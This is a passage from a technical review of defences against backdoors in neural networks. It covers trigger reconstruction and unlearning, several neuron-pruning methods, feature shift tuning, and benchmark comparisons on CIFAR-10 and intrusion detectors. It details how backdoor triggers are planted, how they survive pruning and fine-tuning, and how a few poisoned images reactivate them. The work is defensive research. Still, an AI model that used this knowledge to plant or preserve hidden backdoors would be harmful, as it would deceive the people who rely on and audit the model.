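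In the control, training on clean images alone left the ASR above 93% on the four BadNets models, so unlearning depended on the triggered images there. On the two Trojan Attack models, clean training removed most of the backdoor from one and all of it from the other. The reconstructed trigger therefore added little on these two models, lowering the ASR from 10.9% to 3.7% on the first and leaving the second no better than clean training had.

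Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack is easy to undo because it retunes a few specific neurons, which a little clean training can reset, whereas BadNets poisoning changes every layer. Another possible reason is that the Trojan Attack models misclassified almost 30% of clean test images, so clean training had many errors to correct and would have changed the weights substantially. Wu and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 had a greater effect on models that still made errors on the fine-tuning images.

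The 2018 account, in which clean training can't change neurons that are dormant on clean images, explains less of these results. In the BadNets models, the top-ranked neurons were on average 12% to 25% as active on clean images as on triggered ones. Some may have been inactive on clean images, but clean training could have changed the others, and it still mostly failed to disable the backdoor.

The paper concludes that unlearning "clearly provides the best mitigation performance". That is a fair overall conclusion, because only unlearning worked on all six models. On the BadNets models alone, however, pruning the last convolutional layer did at least as well. Pruning left an attack success rate below 1% on both YouTube Face and PubFig, where unlearning left more than 6%, and it reduced accuracy less on traffic signs. It also needed much less computation. But the defender has to find the right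 layer by trial and needs a reconstructed trigger that activates the right neurons.

### Why a working trigger can point to the wrong neurons

Wang and colleagues measured how well the two triggers matched inside the models by listing the top 1% of neurons for each and dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The ratio was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets models, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan Attack models. The face network in the Trojan Attack models has 4,096 neurons in its second-to-last layer, so each list holds about 41, and a ratio of 0.10 means the lists share about eight.

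The search looks for any small patch that produces the target label, whether or not it works through the same neurons as the attacker's trigger. If a model has several routes to the label, the search finds the one that needs the smallest patch, and pruning that route leaves the others open. The experiment failed to find the units, which doesn't show that the backdoor was spread out. The Trojan Attack starts from a handful of chosen neurons, so ranking neurons by their response to the real trigger might have found a small set to prune, but the experiment ranked them only by their response to the reconstructed one.

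Unlearning depends less than pruning on how accurately the trigger is reconstructed, because it isn't limited to a chosen list of neurons. Training can change any weight that helps turn a triggered image into the target label, including weights in later layers that several routes share. The reconstruction still matters somewhat, as the gap between 6.7% and 0.0% on YouTube Face suggests.

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, measured how large that dependence can be. They planted 3-by-3-pixel triggers in a CIFAR-10 classifier and repeated the reconstruction from different random starting points. The reconstructed triggers varied widely, and many worked better than the attacker's own. A backdoored model therefore responds to a whole family of triggers. For example, a model trained on a checkerboard pattern also responded to the inverted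 checkerboard and to patterns in between.

Qiao and colleagues then tested 51 black-and-white trigger patterns, which cover all 512 possible ones if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same. Unlearning with a single reconstructed trigger left an ASR of 2.4% to 51.4%, depending on the pattern and the run. When they instead trained small networks to generate many different working triggers and used samples from these for unlearning, the ASR fell to between 1.2% and 5.9%. The average was 3.4%, close to the 2.4% from unlearning with the real trigger. They assumed that the defender knows the trigger's size, which a real defender may not.

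Repeating reconstruction and unlearning also helps. Wang and colleagues planted nine separate squares that all led to the same traffic-sign label. One round removed only one of them, but three rounds brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%. Even so, removing the known triggers may not remove the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) unlearned the real trigger until it did little better than chance on most attacks. They could often still produce the attacker's label with other patterns, though they had to compute a new pattern for each image.

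### A backdoor that neither pruning nor fine-tuning removed

The 2019 network intrusion study by Bachl and colleagues is a counterexample to the idea that a backdoor occupies its own neurons. As the previous section described, pruning by low activation failed on their detector. The backdoor used the time-to-live value, a counter in each internet packet that limits how many times routers can pass the packet on. This counter normally stays constant within a connection. It varied in only 7 of more than 2 million connections in one of their two datasets, and in only 965 connections in the other. Changing the first packet's counter by one therefore made a rare and very simple signal, and the backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of the attacks that carried it.

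The 2019 study tested several explanations for why pruning failed. It counted how often each neuron fired instead of measuring how strongly. It examined whether dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, had spread the backdoor across the network. It also reversed the attack so that harmless traffic looked malicious, in case the shortage of attack examples was to blame. Pruning did not remove the backdoor in any of these cases.

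The conclusion that most neurons serve both purposes is based on intermediate correlations, which are weaker evidence than they seem. A correlation shows that a neuron responds to the trigger, but not that the backdoor depends on that neuron. A neuron that fired only for the trigger would also have a correlation below 1 if it fired more strongly on some inputs containing the trigger than on others.

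Fine-tuning on clean traffic did little better. It eventually lowered the backdoor's success slightly, but only after using more computation than training a new model from scratch. Bachl and colleagues also tried many combinations of pruning and fine-tuning. Only the one that pruned part of the first layer had a noticeable effect after an epoch of training, and it worked mainly on one of the two datasets. They suspect the first layer mattered because the trigger was simple.

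The same backdoor was much easier to remove from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests that ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. Bachl and colleagues pruned the leaves that clean traffic used least. On one dataset, this brought the backdoor's success close to zero, and clean accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves gone. On the dataset with the 965 varying connections, about 30% of the backdoor's success remained, probably because some ordinary traffic used the same leaves. With the same data and trigger, the dormancy idea from 2018 held fairly well for the forest but failed for the neural network, so where a backdoor ends up depends on the kind of model as well as the attack.

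Results from one small, fully connected network support few broader conclusions. Bachl and colleagues did not rank neurons by their response to the trigger, as Wang and colleagues did, or retrain on triggered traffic with correct labels. Their study shows that two defences failed without the trigger, but not whether either would have worked with it.

Results are mixed for other models that handle tabular data (records made up of separate fields, like these connections). *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter et al., 2023) tested transformers, the network design behind most language models. Removing a backdoor required pruning half of the output neurons in the feed-forward layers, and clean accuracy fell steadily during pruning, which again suggests shared neurons. But fine-tuning the pruned model on 20,000 clean records restored most of the accuracy without bringing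 the backdoor back. *CatBack* (2025) pruned up to 90% of the feed-forward neurons in two such models and fine-tuned for five epochs. In one model, this removed the backdoor on two-class tasks with smaller datasets, but not on those with large datasets. In the other, the ASR stayed high.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a later study of intrusion detection, did remove a time-to-live backdoor by cutting weights, using data that contained the trigger. The researchers trained a fully connected network with about 10,500 weights to classify attacks as harmless when the highest time-to-live value in a connection was 66, just above the ordinary range of 62 to 64. They calculated how much each input contributed to each decision and grouped connections with similar contributions. This separated the triggered connections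 from the rest and pointed to the time-to-live field. They then set to zero the first-layer weights that carried this field along the routes triggered traffic commonly used.

Pruning raised the network's detection rate for attacks with the trigger from 5.2% to 90.9%, the same as for attacks without it, and required no retraining. In a version with the trigger in two fields, the rate rose from 0% to 90.5%. Høyheim and colleagues tested only one synthetic dataset, and their task was easier than most because the trigger entered the network through one or two inputs that the detector could largely do without. In an image model, the pixels that hold a trigger such as a white square also carry part of the picture, so there is no equivalent input to disconnect.

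## Finding backdoor neurons by disturbing them: image classifiers on CIFAR-10

In 2019, defenders used a reconstructed trigger to decide which neurons to prune. This works best when the trigger is a small fixed patch. Later attacks bend the whole image slightly or compute a different trigger for each image, so there is no single patch to reconstruct. From 2021 on, several groups therefore disturbed the network instead of the image. They looked for neurons that were unusually sensitive to the disturbance, rather than unusually inactive ones as the 2018 method had.

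Most of this work used the same test bed. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ResNet-18 is a fairly small convolutional network. It has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 channels. The methods below prune whole channels, though the papers often call them neurons or filters. The attacks fall into five families:

- A fixed patch, as in BadNets, which here means a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in one corner.
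- A blended trigger, which is a faint pattern laid over the whole image.
- A warped trigger, which bends the image slightly.
- An input-dependent trigger, which a second network generates separately for each image.
- A clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so that every label in the training data is correct.

### Sensitive neurons instead of silent ones

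Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its constant term, the bias, by $1+\xi$. They limited every $\delta$ and $\xi$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, then searched for the combination that does the most damage on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\; L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

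Here $L$ is the average error on clean images, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor.

When neurons were disturbed within the same limit $\epsilon$, backdoored models made more errors than a clean one. Most of those errors went to the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger. BadNets poisoning makes the target class larger (7,250 training images against 4,750 for each other class), and this imbalance alone might have caused the bias. Wu and Wang checked this by training a clean model on equally imbalanced data, and its error rate under disturbance stayed close to that of the ordinary clean model.

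A small example shows how this can wake a dormant neuron. Suppose that on a clean image a neuron's weighted inputs add up to −1 and its bias is 0.8. The total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. Shrinking the weights by 40% and raising the bias by 40% gives −0.6 + 1.12 = 0.52, and the neuron now fires without the trigger. If both terms were negative, no rescaling of that neuron alone could wake it, although changes in earlier layers still might. (ResNet-18 has normalisation steps that would cancel such changes, so Wu and Wang disturbed the scale and shift of those steps instead.)

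To turn this into a cure, they gave every neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1, and training adjusts them to solve

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the masked network's error on clean images, and the second is its error under the worst disturbance. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the second term gets most of the weight. Each of 2,000 rounds takes one step to worsen the disturbance, with $\epsilon = 0.4$, and one step to improve the masks. At the end, the method removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Because it learns only 4,810 masks rather than 11 million weights, it can work with few images. The main tests used 500 images, or 1% of the training set.

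Each cell below gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | No cure | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.0% (93.7%) | 11.7% (90.5%) | 5.3% (92.2%) | 0.5% (90.2%) |
| Blended noise | 100.0% (94.8%) | 47.2% (92.1%) | 65.4% (92.4%) | 0.5% (93.4%) |
| Input-dependent, one target | 98.5% (93.9%) | 1.0% (88.7%) | 20.7% (91.6%) | 0.9% (92.6%) |
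| Clean-label, patches | 99.9% (93.8%) | 12.5% (91.3%) | 3.4% (91.9%) | 4.0% (92.7%) |
| Clean-label, wave pattern | 94.3% (93.6%) | 0.4% (91.2%) | 0.3% (91.6%) | 0.3% (93.4%) |

Fine-tuning did better at twice the learning rate. Against blended noise, this cut the ASR to 10.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 89.0%. Fine-pruning was at a disadvantage because it prunes only the last convolutional layer, while Wu and Wang's method can prune any layer.

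The disturbance mainly helped preserve clean accuracy. When Wu and Wang learned the masks without it, pruning a little over 5% of the neurons still removed the BadNets backdoor, but accuracy dropped markedly as they pruned further. These masks ranked backdoor neurons among the first to prune, but mixed useful neurons in with them. The disturbance made the backdoor easier to find, which let the defender take advantage of its separability.

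### Ranking channels without any data

A trigger is a small change to an image that causes a large change in the output. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, therefore looked for channels that can amplify small changes. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Calculating it exactly for a deep network is hard, but the weights give an upper limit. For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

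$$\|F^{(l)}_k\|_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \|w^{(l)}_k\|\;\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

where $w^{(l)}_k$ holds the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any input. All channels in a layer share the same product, so ranking them requires only their own weights. The method removes any channel whose value is more than $u$ standard deviations above the average for its layer, with $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10. If the values followed a bell curve, about one channel in 740 would exceed that by chance.

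To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the real trigger changed each channel's activity in a BadNets model. The channels with the largest changes mostly had unusually high limits too. Across seven attacks, pruning reduced the average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. The pruning took under three seconds on an ordinary processor and required no images.

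The weak point is the choice of $u$. Zheng and colleagues found that values between 3 and 4 worked on most of the networks they tried, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the other designs.

### Unlearning the ordinary task to expose the backdoor

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, used unlearning to decide what to prune. They did not unlearn the backdoor, which would require triggered images. They made a copy of the model unlearn its ordinary task and looked at what was left. The procedure has three steps:

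1. Train the copy to increase its error on 500 clean images, adjusting every weight, until accuracy falls to chance (10% on CIFAR-10).
2. Freeze those damaged weights and learn one mask value per channel that restores accuracy on the same images.
3. Return to the original model and prune the channels whose masks ended up lowest.

After the first step, the damaged copy tends to assign the attacker's target label to every image, which also reveals the target. Restoring accuracy then means turning down the channels that push predictions towards that label. Li and colleagues give a slightly different explanation of the second step, in which the network reuses dormant backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. Either way, the recovery has to be coarser than the damage, because when they let individual weights recover as well, training largely reversed the first step and left the backdoor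 features in place.

Both steps are necessary. On a BadNets model, learning masks without the damage left the ASR at 100%, and pruning straight after the damage removed the backdoor but left clean accuracy at 40.5%. The full procedure reduced the ASR to 0.2% and kept clean accuracy at 92.2%. Across 12 attacks, it reduced the average ASR from 96.3% to 5.0%, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced it to 14.3% and fine-pruning to 56.5%.

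### How many channels carry the backdoor

Li and colleagues removed 41 channels, or 0.9% of the network, to stop the BadNets backdoor, and 28 to stop a blended one. These shares are far below the 68% to 82% of a layer removed in the 2018 experiments, where most of the removed channels were probably idle.

In their threshold tests, the BadNets attack still worked on 95.5% of images after 11 channels were pruned and on 81% after 23, but it had almost disappeared after 41. Clean accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 92.2% between 23 and 41 channels, so the defender had no visible sign of when to stop. The backdoor survived the loss of its 23 top-ranked channels, which suggests redundancy of the kind Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, unless the method ranked the most important channels too low.

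The number of channels removed does not depend on the backdoor alone. In Wu and Wang's own experiments, their method removed 233 channels to stop the blended-noise trigger. When Li and colleagues ran it on the same kind of network and trigger, it removed 42 and left nearly the same ASR. The two groups trained different models and set the pruning threshold differently.

Removing more channels can leave more of the backdoor in place. When Wu and Wang used ten steps of disturbance per round instead of the usual one, the method pruned 296 channels instead of 233, but the ASR was 31.3% instead of 0.5%. They suggest that a strong disturbance makes too many neurons look suspicious, so the method fails to identify the ones that matter.

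The design of the network also makes a large difference. Wu and Wang used the same poisoned data to plant a square trigger in two models that read handwritten digits. In a small convolutional network, removing 2 channels from the second layer cut the ASR to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. When they pruned only that network's fully connected layer, they had to remove 150 of 512 neurons, and accuracy fell by almost 7 points. In the other model, which was fully connected, they removed 560 of 2,000 neurons, and accuracy fell by 4 points. This may help explain why pruning failed on Bachl and colleagues' intrusion detector, which was also fully connected, although they ranked neurons by activity.

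Li and colleagues restricted their search to one of ResNet-18's four blocks of layers at a time. Each search removed 55 to 67 channels and left an ASR of 6.5% to 10%. Searching the whole network removed only 41 channels and left a lower ASR. Pruning the first block lowered clean accuracy by 20 points, while pruning the last did not lower it. So the BadNets backdoor involved few channels, but they were spread across several depths.

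### Which triggers resist pruning

The results below are from Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with 500 clean images. For the two newer methods, each cell gives the number of channels removed and then the remaining ASR.

| Attack | Fine-pruning, ASR | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 15.1% | 94, 0.5% | 41, 0.2% |
| Blended noise | 68.2% | 42, 0.5% | 28, 0.3% |
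| Warped | 68.9% | 126, 13.1% | 92, 11.0% |
| Input-dependent | 41.7% | 69, 9.2% | 59, 15.2% |
| Clean-label, patch | 24.4% | 135, 15.2% | 103, 8.9% |
| Clean-label, wave pattern | 19.2% | 88, 1.2% | 73, 0.4% |
| Feature collision | 98.5% | 199, 74.8% | 155, 1.8% |

Blended noise needed the fewest cuts with both methods. Warped triggers and the clean-label patch needed more than twice as many cuts as the BadNets patch with Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, and about 1.4 times as many with Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Both methods still left an ASR of 9% to 15% on these two attacks. The wave pattern also has clean labels, and both methods removed it almost completely, so clean labels alone don't explain the difference.

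In the feature-collision attack, the attacker optimises the poisoned images so that the backdoor's internal features coincide with clean ones. Wu and Wang's method removed 199 channels and lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 82.0%, but still left three quarters of the attack working. Li and colleagues suspect that Wu and Wang's disturbance can't pick out backdoor neurons that clean features share. Their own method removed this backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so the backdoor was easier to separate from clean features than Wu and Wang's result suggested.

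Both methods work less well when fewer images are poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned BadNets images, both left an ASR below 1% and clean accuracy above 91%. With 500, Wu and Wang's method left an ASR of 75.8% and accuracy of 59.4%, while Li and colleagues' left 5.3% and 84.8%. With 250, both brought the ASR to zero, but only by damaging the model. Accuracy fell to 14.4% with Wu and Wang's method and 56.3% with Li and colleagues', and fine-tuning after pruning raised the latter only to 77.3%. Li and colleagues think a backdoor trained on fewer poisoned images is better hidden among clean neurons.

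Some of this may come from how Zheng and colleagues ran Adversarial Neuron Pruning. They report an accuracy of 78.8% for it at 2,500 poisoned images, whereas Wu and Wang reported 90.2% with the same share of poisoned images. Zheng and colleagues found that the poisoning rate had little effect on their own method. Their worst result was an ASR of about 10%, for a clean-label attack at the lowest rate.

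The amount of clean data has a less regular effect. With 5,000 clean images, Wu and Wang's pruning reduced accuracy by less than one point on every attack. With 50, it still kept the average ASR below 6%, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points, and results on blended noise varied a lot between runs. Fine-tuning on the same 50 images left the blended backdoor intact. More data could harm Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. When Li and colleagues used 5,000 images, clean accuracy on the input-dependent and clean-label patch attacks fell from nearly 90% to under 30%, perhaps because a longer unlearning stage led the method to prune clean neurons.

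### The same methods in larger tests

Each team tuned its method on a few networks and compared it with rival methods it had set up itself. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because differences in setup had made published comparisons unfair. The 2024 version covers 11,492 pairings of attack and defence, across four network designs, four datasets and five poisoning rates.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* used that software to run more than 122,000 experiments, testing 16 defences against eight attacks on three datasets, with four network designs and three poisoning rates. None of the newer pruning methods had better median results than fine-pruning, which dates from 2018, though Adversarial Neuron Pruning and the Lipschitz method came close. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did worse than Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the method it was meant to improve on.

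The ranking of attacks changed too. Blended triggers, the easiest to remove in Li and colleagues' tests, were one of the two hardest, along with a barely visible trigger that differs from image to image. The blended pattern may matter, because Li and colleagues used random noise, as did Wu and Wang, whereas the survey describes blending in a picture, such as a cartoon cat, which could share more features with ordinary images. Results on plain BadNets patches also varied widely for most methods, although most had used that attack as their starting point.

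Unlike BackdoorBench, the survey found that the poisoning rate made little difference to most cures. This may still be consistent with the collapse Li and colleagues saw, because a summary over eight attacks, three datasets and four networks can hide a strong effect in one combination.

The survey gives two reasons for the uneven results. Researchers had typically noticed a pattern in a few backdoored models, such as high Lipschitz bounds, and based a removal method on it, but the pattern did not hold for all backdoored models. Most removal methods also have settings that a defender can tune only for accuracy on clean data.

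### Pruning and fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Only two of the survey's 16 repair methods clearly beat plain fine-tuning, and both change weights instead of removing channels. FT-SAM uses a worst-case disturbance much like Wu and Wang's, but trains the weights to withstand it. SAU is a form of unlearning that doesn't require the trigger. It alters each clean image so that the original model and the partly repaired one misclassify it in the same way, then trains the partly repaired model to classify the altered image correctly.

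Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, accept that fine-tuning methods have performed better but argue that pruning is more robust when little data is available. Their method learns a mask that removes backdoor channels and keeps clean ones, along with an inverse mask that does the opposite. Ordinary pruning tests only whether the removed channels are necessary for the backdoor. Adding the inverse mask also tests whether they are sufficient.

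A second set of learned values marks the channels that both versions keep, to allow for neurons that serve both tasks. In the experiments, between 0.2% and 13% of these values marked channels that one mask or the other could remove, and the rest marked a shared backbone. The method alternates between two steps. It first alters clean images so that the full network and the inverse-masked network make the same mistake, and these images stand in for the unknown trigger. It then adjusts the masks so that the pruned network classifies them correctly.

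The table gives median results over eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs, for different numbers of clean images per class. Each cell lists the ASR, the share of clean accuracy lost, and the shortfall on triggered images, all as percentages. The shortfall is how far the repaired model's accuracy on triggered images falls below the original model's accuracy on clean images. Lower is better for all three.

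| Method | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 / 3.2 / 66.5 | 6.0 / 6.2 / 56.1 | 12.4 / 0.4 / 36.7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 51.4 / 0.0 / 65.8 | 25.2 / 0.0 / 58.5 | 16.7 / 0.0 / 56.9 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 71.1 / 0.0 / 90.2 | 80.6 / 0.0 / 93.3 | 80.6 / 0.0 / 89.6 |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 / 17.3 / 38.9 | 4.7 / 9.8 / 28.5 | 4.2 / 6.5 / 21.2 |
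| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 4.6 / 19.0 / 55.3 | 4.8 / 3.6 / 33.7 | 3.3 / 0.0 / 15.5 |
| SAU (fine-tuning) | 1.9 / 23.5 / 57.7 | 2.0 / 11.6 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 4.5 / 37.1 |

With two images per class, the older pruning methods did little harm to the model but left much of the backdoor in place. Adversarial Neuron Pruning typically lost no accuracy but left the attack half as effective, and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning left most of the attack working. FT-SAM and SAU removed nearly all of the backdoor but lost about a fifth of the model's accuracy or more. The invertible masks lost almost as much accuracy. Their main advantage was that the repaired model classified more triggered images correctly.

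With 100 images per class, FT-SAM was better than the invertible masks on all three measures. With ten per class, the two removed the backdoor about equally well, but FT-SAM lost less clean accuracy and the masks classified more triggered images correctly. These results therefore support pruning only when the defender has very few clean images and wants triggered inputs to get the correct label, rather than just any label other than the attacker's.

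Even then, the masks fail against some attacks. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the BadNets attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time after a repair with 100 images per class, and about 90% of the time with ten per class. Dunnett and colleagues write that performance on ImageNette closely matches the other datasets, but this is true only of the two other attacks they tested. In an image transformer, the masks reduced the ASR to below 7% for BadNets patches but left it at 67% or more for input-dependent triggers.

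The results also still depend on the defence's settings. In one test on traffic signs, raising a single penalty weight from 10 to 15 increased the ASR for an input-dependent trigger from 1.1% to 52.1%. The loss of clean accuracy rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%, so a defender would have had little reason to suspect that the defence had failed.

Pruning did even worse in the 2026 tests on object detectors described earlier. But Dunnett and colleagues ranked channels by activity, as the 2018 method did, so a learned mask might still work for detectors.

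## Whether a cured image classifier still holds its backdoor

A cure that brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero may have removed the backdoor, or it may only have broken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The ASR is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have retrained cured models on a few poisoned images and compared their internal activity with that of the original backdoored models.

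### Why fine-tuning fails on lightly poisoned models

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers by adjusting either every weight or only the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. When at least 10% of the training images were poisoned, tuning only the last layer cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, it left an average ASR of 91%, no better than doing nothing, while tuning every weight left 74%.

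The researchers plotted the features of two backdoored models, with poisoning rates of 10% and 1%. Triggered images formed their own cluster in the 10% model but were mixed in with clean images of the target class in the 1% model. A last layer that assigns those clean images to the target class will therefore tend to assign the triggered ones to it too. This doesn't rule out Wu and colleagues' explanation that some models make too few errors on the fine-tuning images to change much.

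The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so they are weak evidence on their own, but an experiment supports them. Min and colleagues randomised the last layer's weights, froze them and trained only the earlier layers, which forced the features to change. The average attack success rate fell to 15%, and accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%.

Their full method, feature shift tuning, trains the whole network from a random last layer and penalises any return to the old one:

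$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; L(\theta, w) + \alpha\,\langle w, w_{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad\text{with}\quad \|w\| = \|w_{\text{ori}}\|$$

Here $L$ is the error on clean images, $\theta$ the weights of the earlier layers, $w$ the new last layer and $w_{\text{ori}}$ the backdoored one. The second term is large when $w$ and $w_{\text{ori}}$ point the same way. Fixing the length of $w$ stops training from lowering that term indefinitely just by making $w$ larger.

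Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, feature shift tuning left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5% and a clean accuracy of 93.1%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average ASR of 7.9% and a clean accuracy of 90.6%. Its average ASR would have been 2.9% without one clean-label attack that still worked 98% of the time. The gap was wider on traffic signs, where ASR was 0.4% after feature shift tuning and 15.7% after pruning.

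Feature shift tuning worked even with 50 clean images. But Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* that leading cures do much worse when the clean images come from a different source than the model's training data.

### A few poisoned images bring the backdoor back

A year later, Min, Qin and colleagues tested whether cures like their own had removed the backdoor (*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, 2024). They trained cured CIFAR-10 models for five passes over 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned. The original attack had used about 2,500 poisoned images.

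They kept the number this low because a model that never had a backdoor could otherwise learn one from scratch. Ten images with the patch trigger were enough to raise such a model's attack success rate significantly.

The table gives the ASR before and after this retraining, in percent, with the number of poisoned images in brackets. I-BAU is a form of adversarial training, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and unlearns it.

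| Model | Patch (5) | Blended noise (1) | Image-specific trigger (10) | Clean-label (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
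| Feature shift tuning | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

After every cure that worked without using the real trigger, the model relearned the backdoor almost at once when retrained. A model that had never been backdoored did not learn it from the same images, so the cured models must have kept something from their first training. Min and colleagues call this "superficial safety".

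Feature shift tuning had looked best by attack success rate, but its models relearned the backdoor as readily as most of the others. In the 2023 plots, the method moved triggered images away from the target class into a cluster of their own. This may explain the relearning, because a network that still represents triggered images separately only has to learn to assign that cluster to the attacker's label to restore the backdoor.

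### How far the cured weights have moved

To find out why unlearning with the real trigger held up, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cured model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{cured}}$$

They then measured the ASR at each value of $t$. For most cures, the ASR was back above 20% once $t$ fell below one half, but for the model that had unlearned the real trigger, it stayed low until more than 80% of the mix came from the backdoored weights.

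Imagine the weights on a line, with the backdoored model at 0 and the backdoor working anywhere below 3. One cure moves the model to 4 and another moves it to 12. Both cured models have an attack success rate of zero. Moving halfway back to 0 takes the first model to 2, where the backdoor works again, but takes the second only to 6, where it doesn't. A few steps of training on poisoned images are more likely to restore the backdoor in the first model than in the second.

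This suggests a repair, which Min and colleagues named Path-Aware Minimization. Each training step temporarily moves the weights a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, computes the update that would correct errors there, and applies it to the weights as they were before the move. In the illustration, the model must behave correctly even at a point $\rho$ closer to 0, so training can't stop just past the edge. The training data are clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels.

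After the same retraining on poisoned images, these models had an average ASR of 4.6%. The cure lowered clean accuracy by about two points. For blended noise, the ASR after retraining fell as $\rho$ increased, from 33.3% at $\rho = 0.1$ to 10.1% at 0.3 and 0.3% at 0.9. The direction of the step also mattered. FT-SAM allows a disturbance in any direction, and combining it with the same reconstructed triggers still left an ASR of 92% to 100% after retraining.

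The results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Min and colleagues used a different $\rho$ for different attacks, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to tune for. They suggest choosing a $\rho$ that keeps clean accuracy above a set level.

### Measuring what remains inside

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the backdoor in a cured model's activity instead of retraining it. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares three models: the backdoored one, the cured one and one trained only on clean data. The calculation has three steps:

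1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose activity changes most when the trigger appears.
2. Run triggered images through all three models and measure how similar the activity of those neurons is to that in the backdoored model.
3. Rescale the similarity so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then average over the layers.

If $S$ is the similarity to the backdoored model in layer $l$, and $N$ the number of layers, this gives

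$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{cured}} - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, if the clean model's similarity in a layer is 0.4 and the cured model's is 0.7, that layer scores 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues measured this coefficient after six cures, all based on further training. It often stayed high even when the ASR was close to zero. It was notably high after feature shift tuning, which fits the idea that this method mainly cuts the last link to the output. It was lower after I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, which all resemble adversarial training.

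They also reactivated the backdoors by slightly altering the trigger, without changing the models. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR by an average of 77 points. Small alterations can fool ordinary models too, so much of that increase isn't evidence of a dormant backdoor. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, the altered triggers worked 94% of the time on cured models and 85% on clean ones. The difference was much clearer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where the figures were 71% and 40%. For most attacks, models with a higher coefficient were also easier to reactivate.

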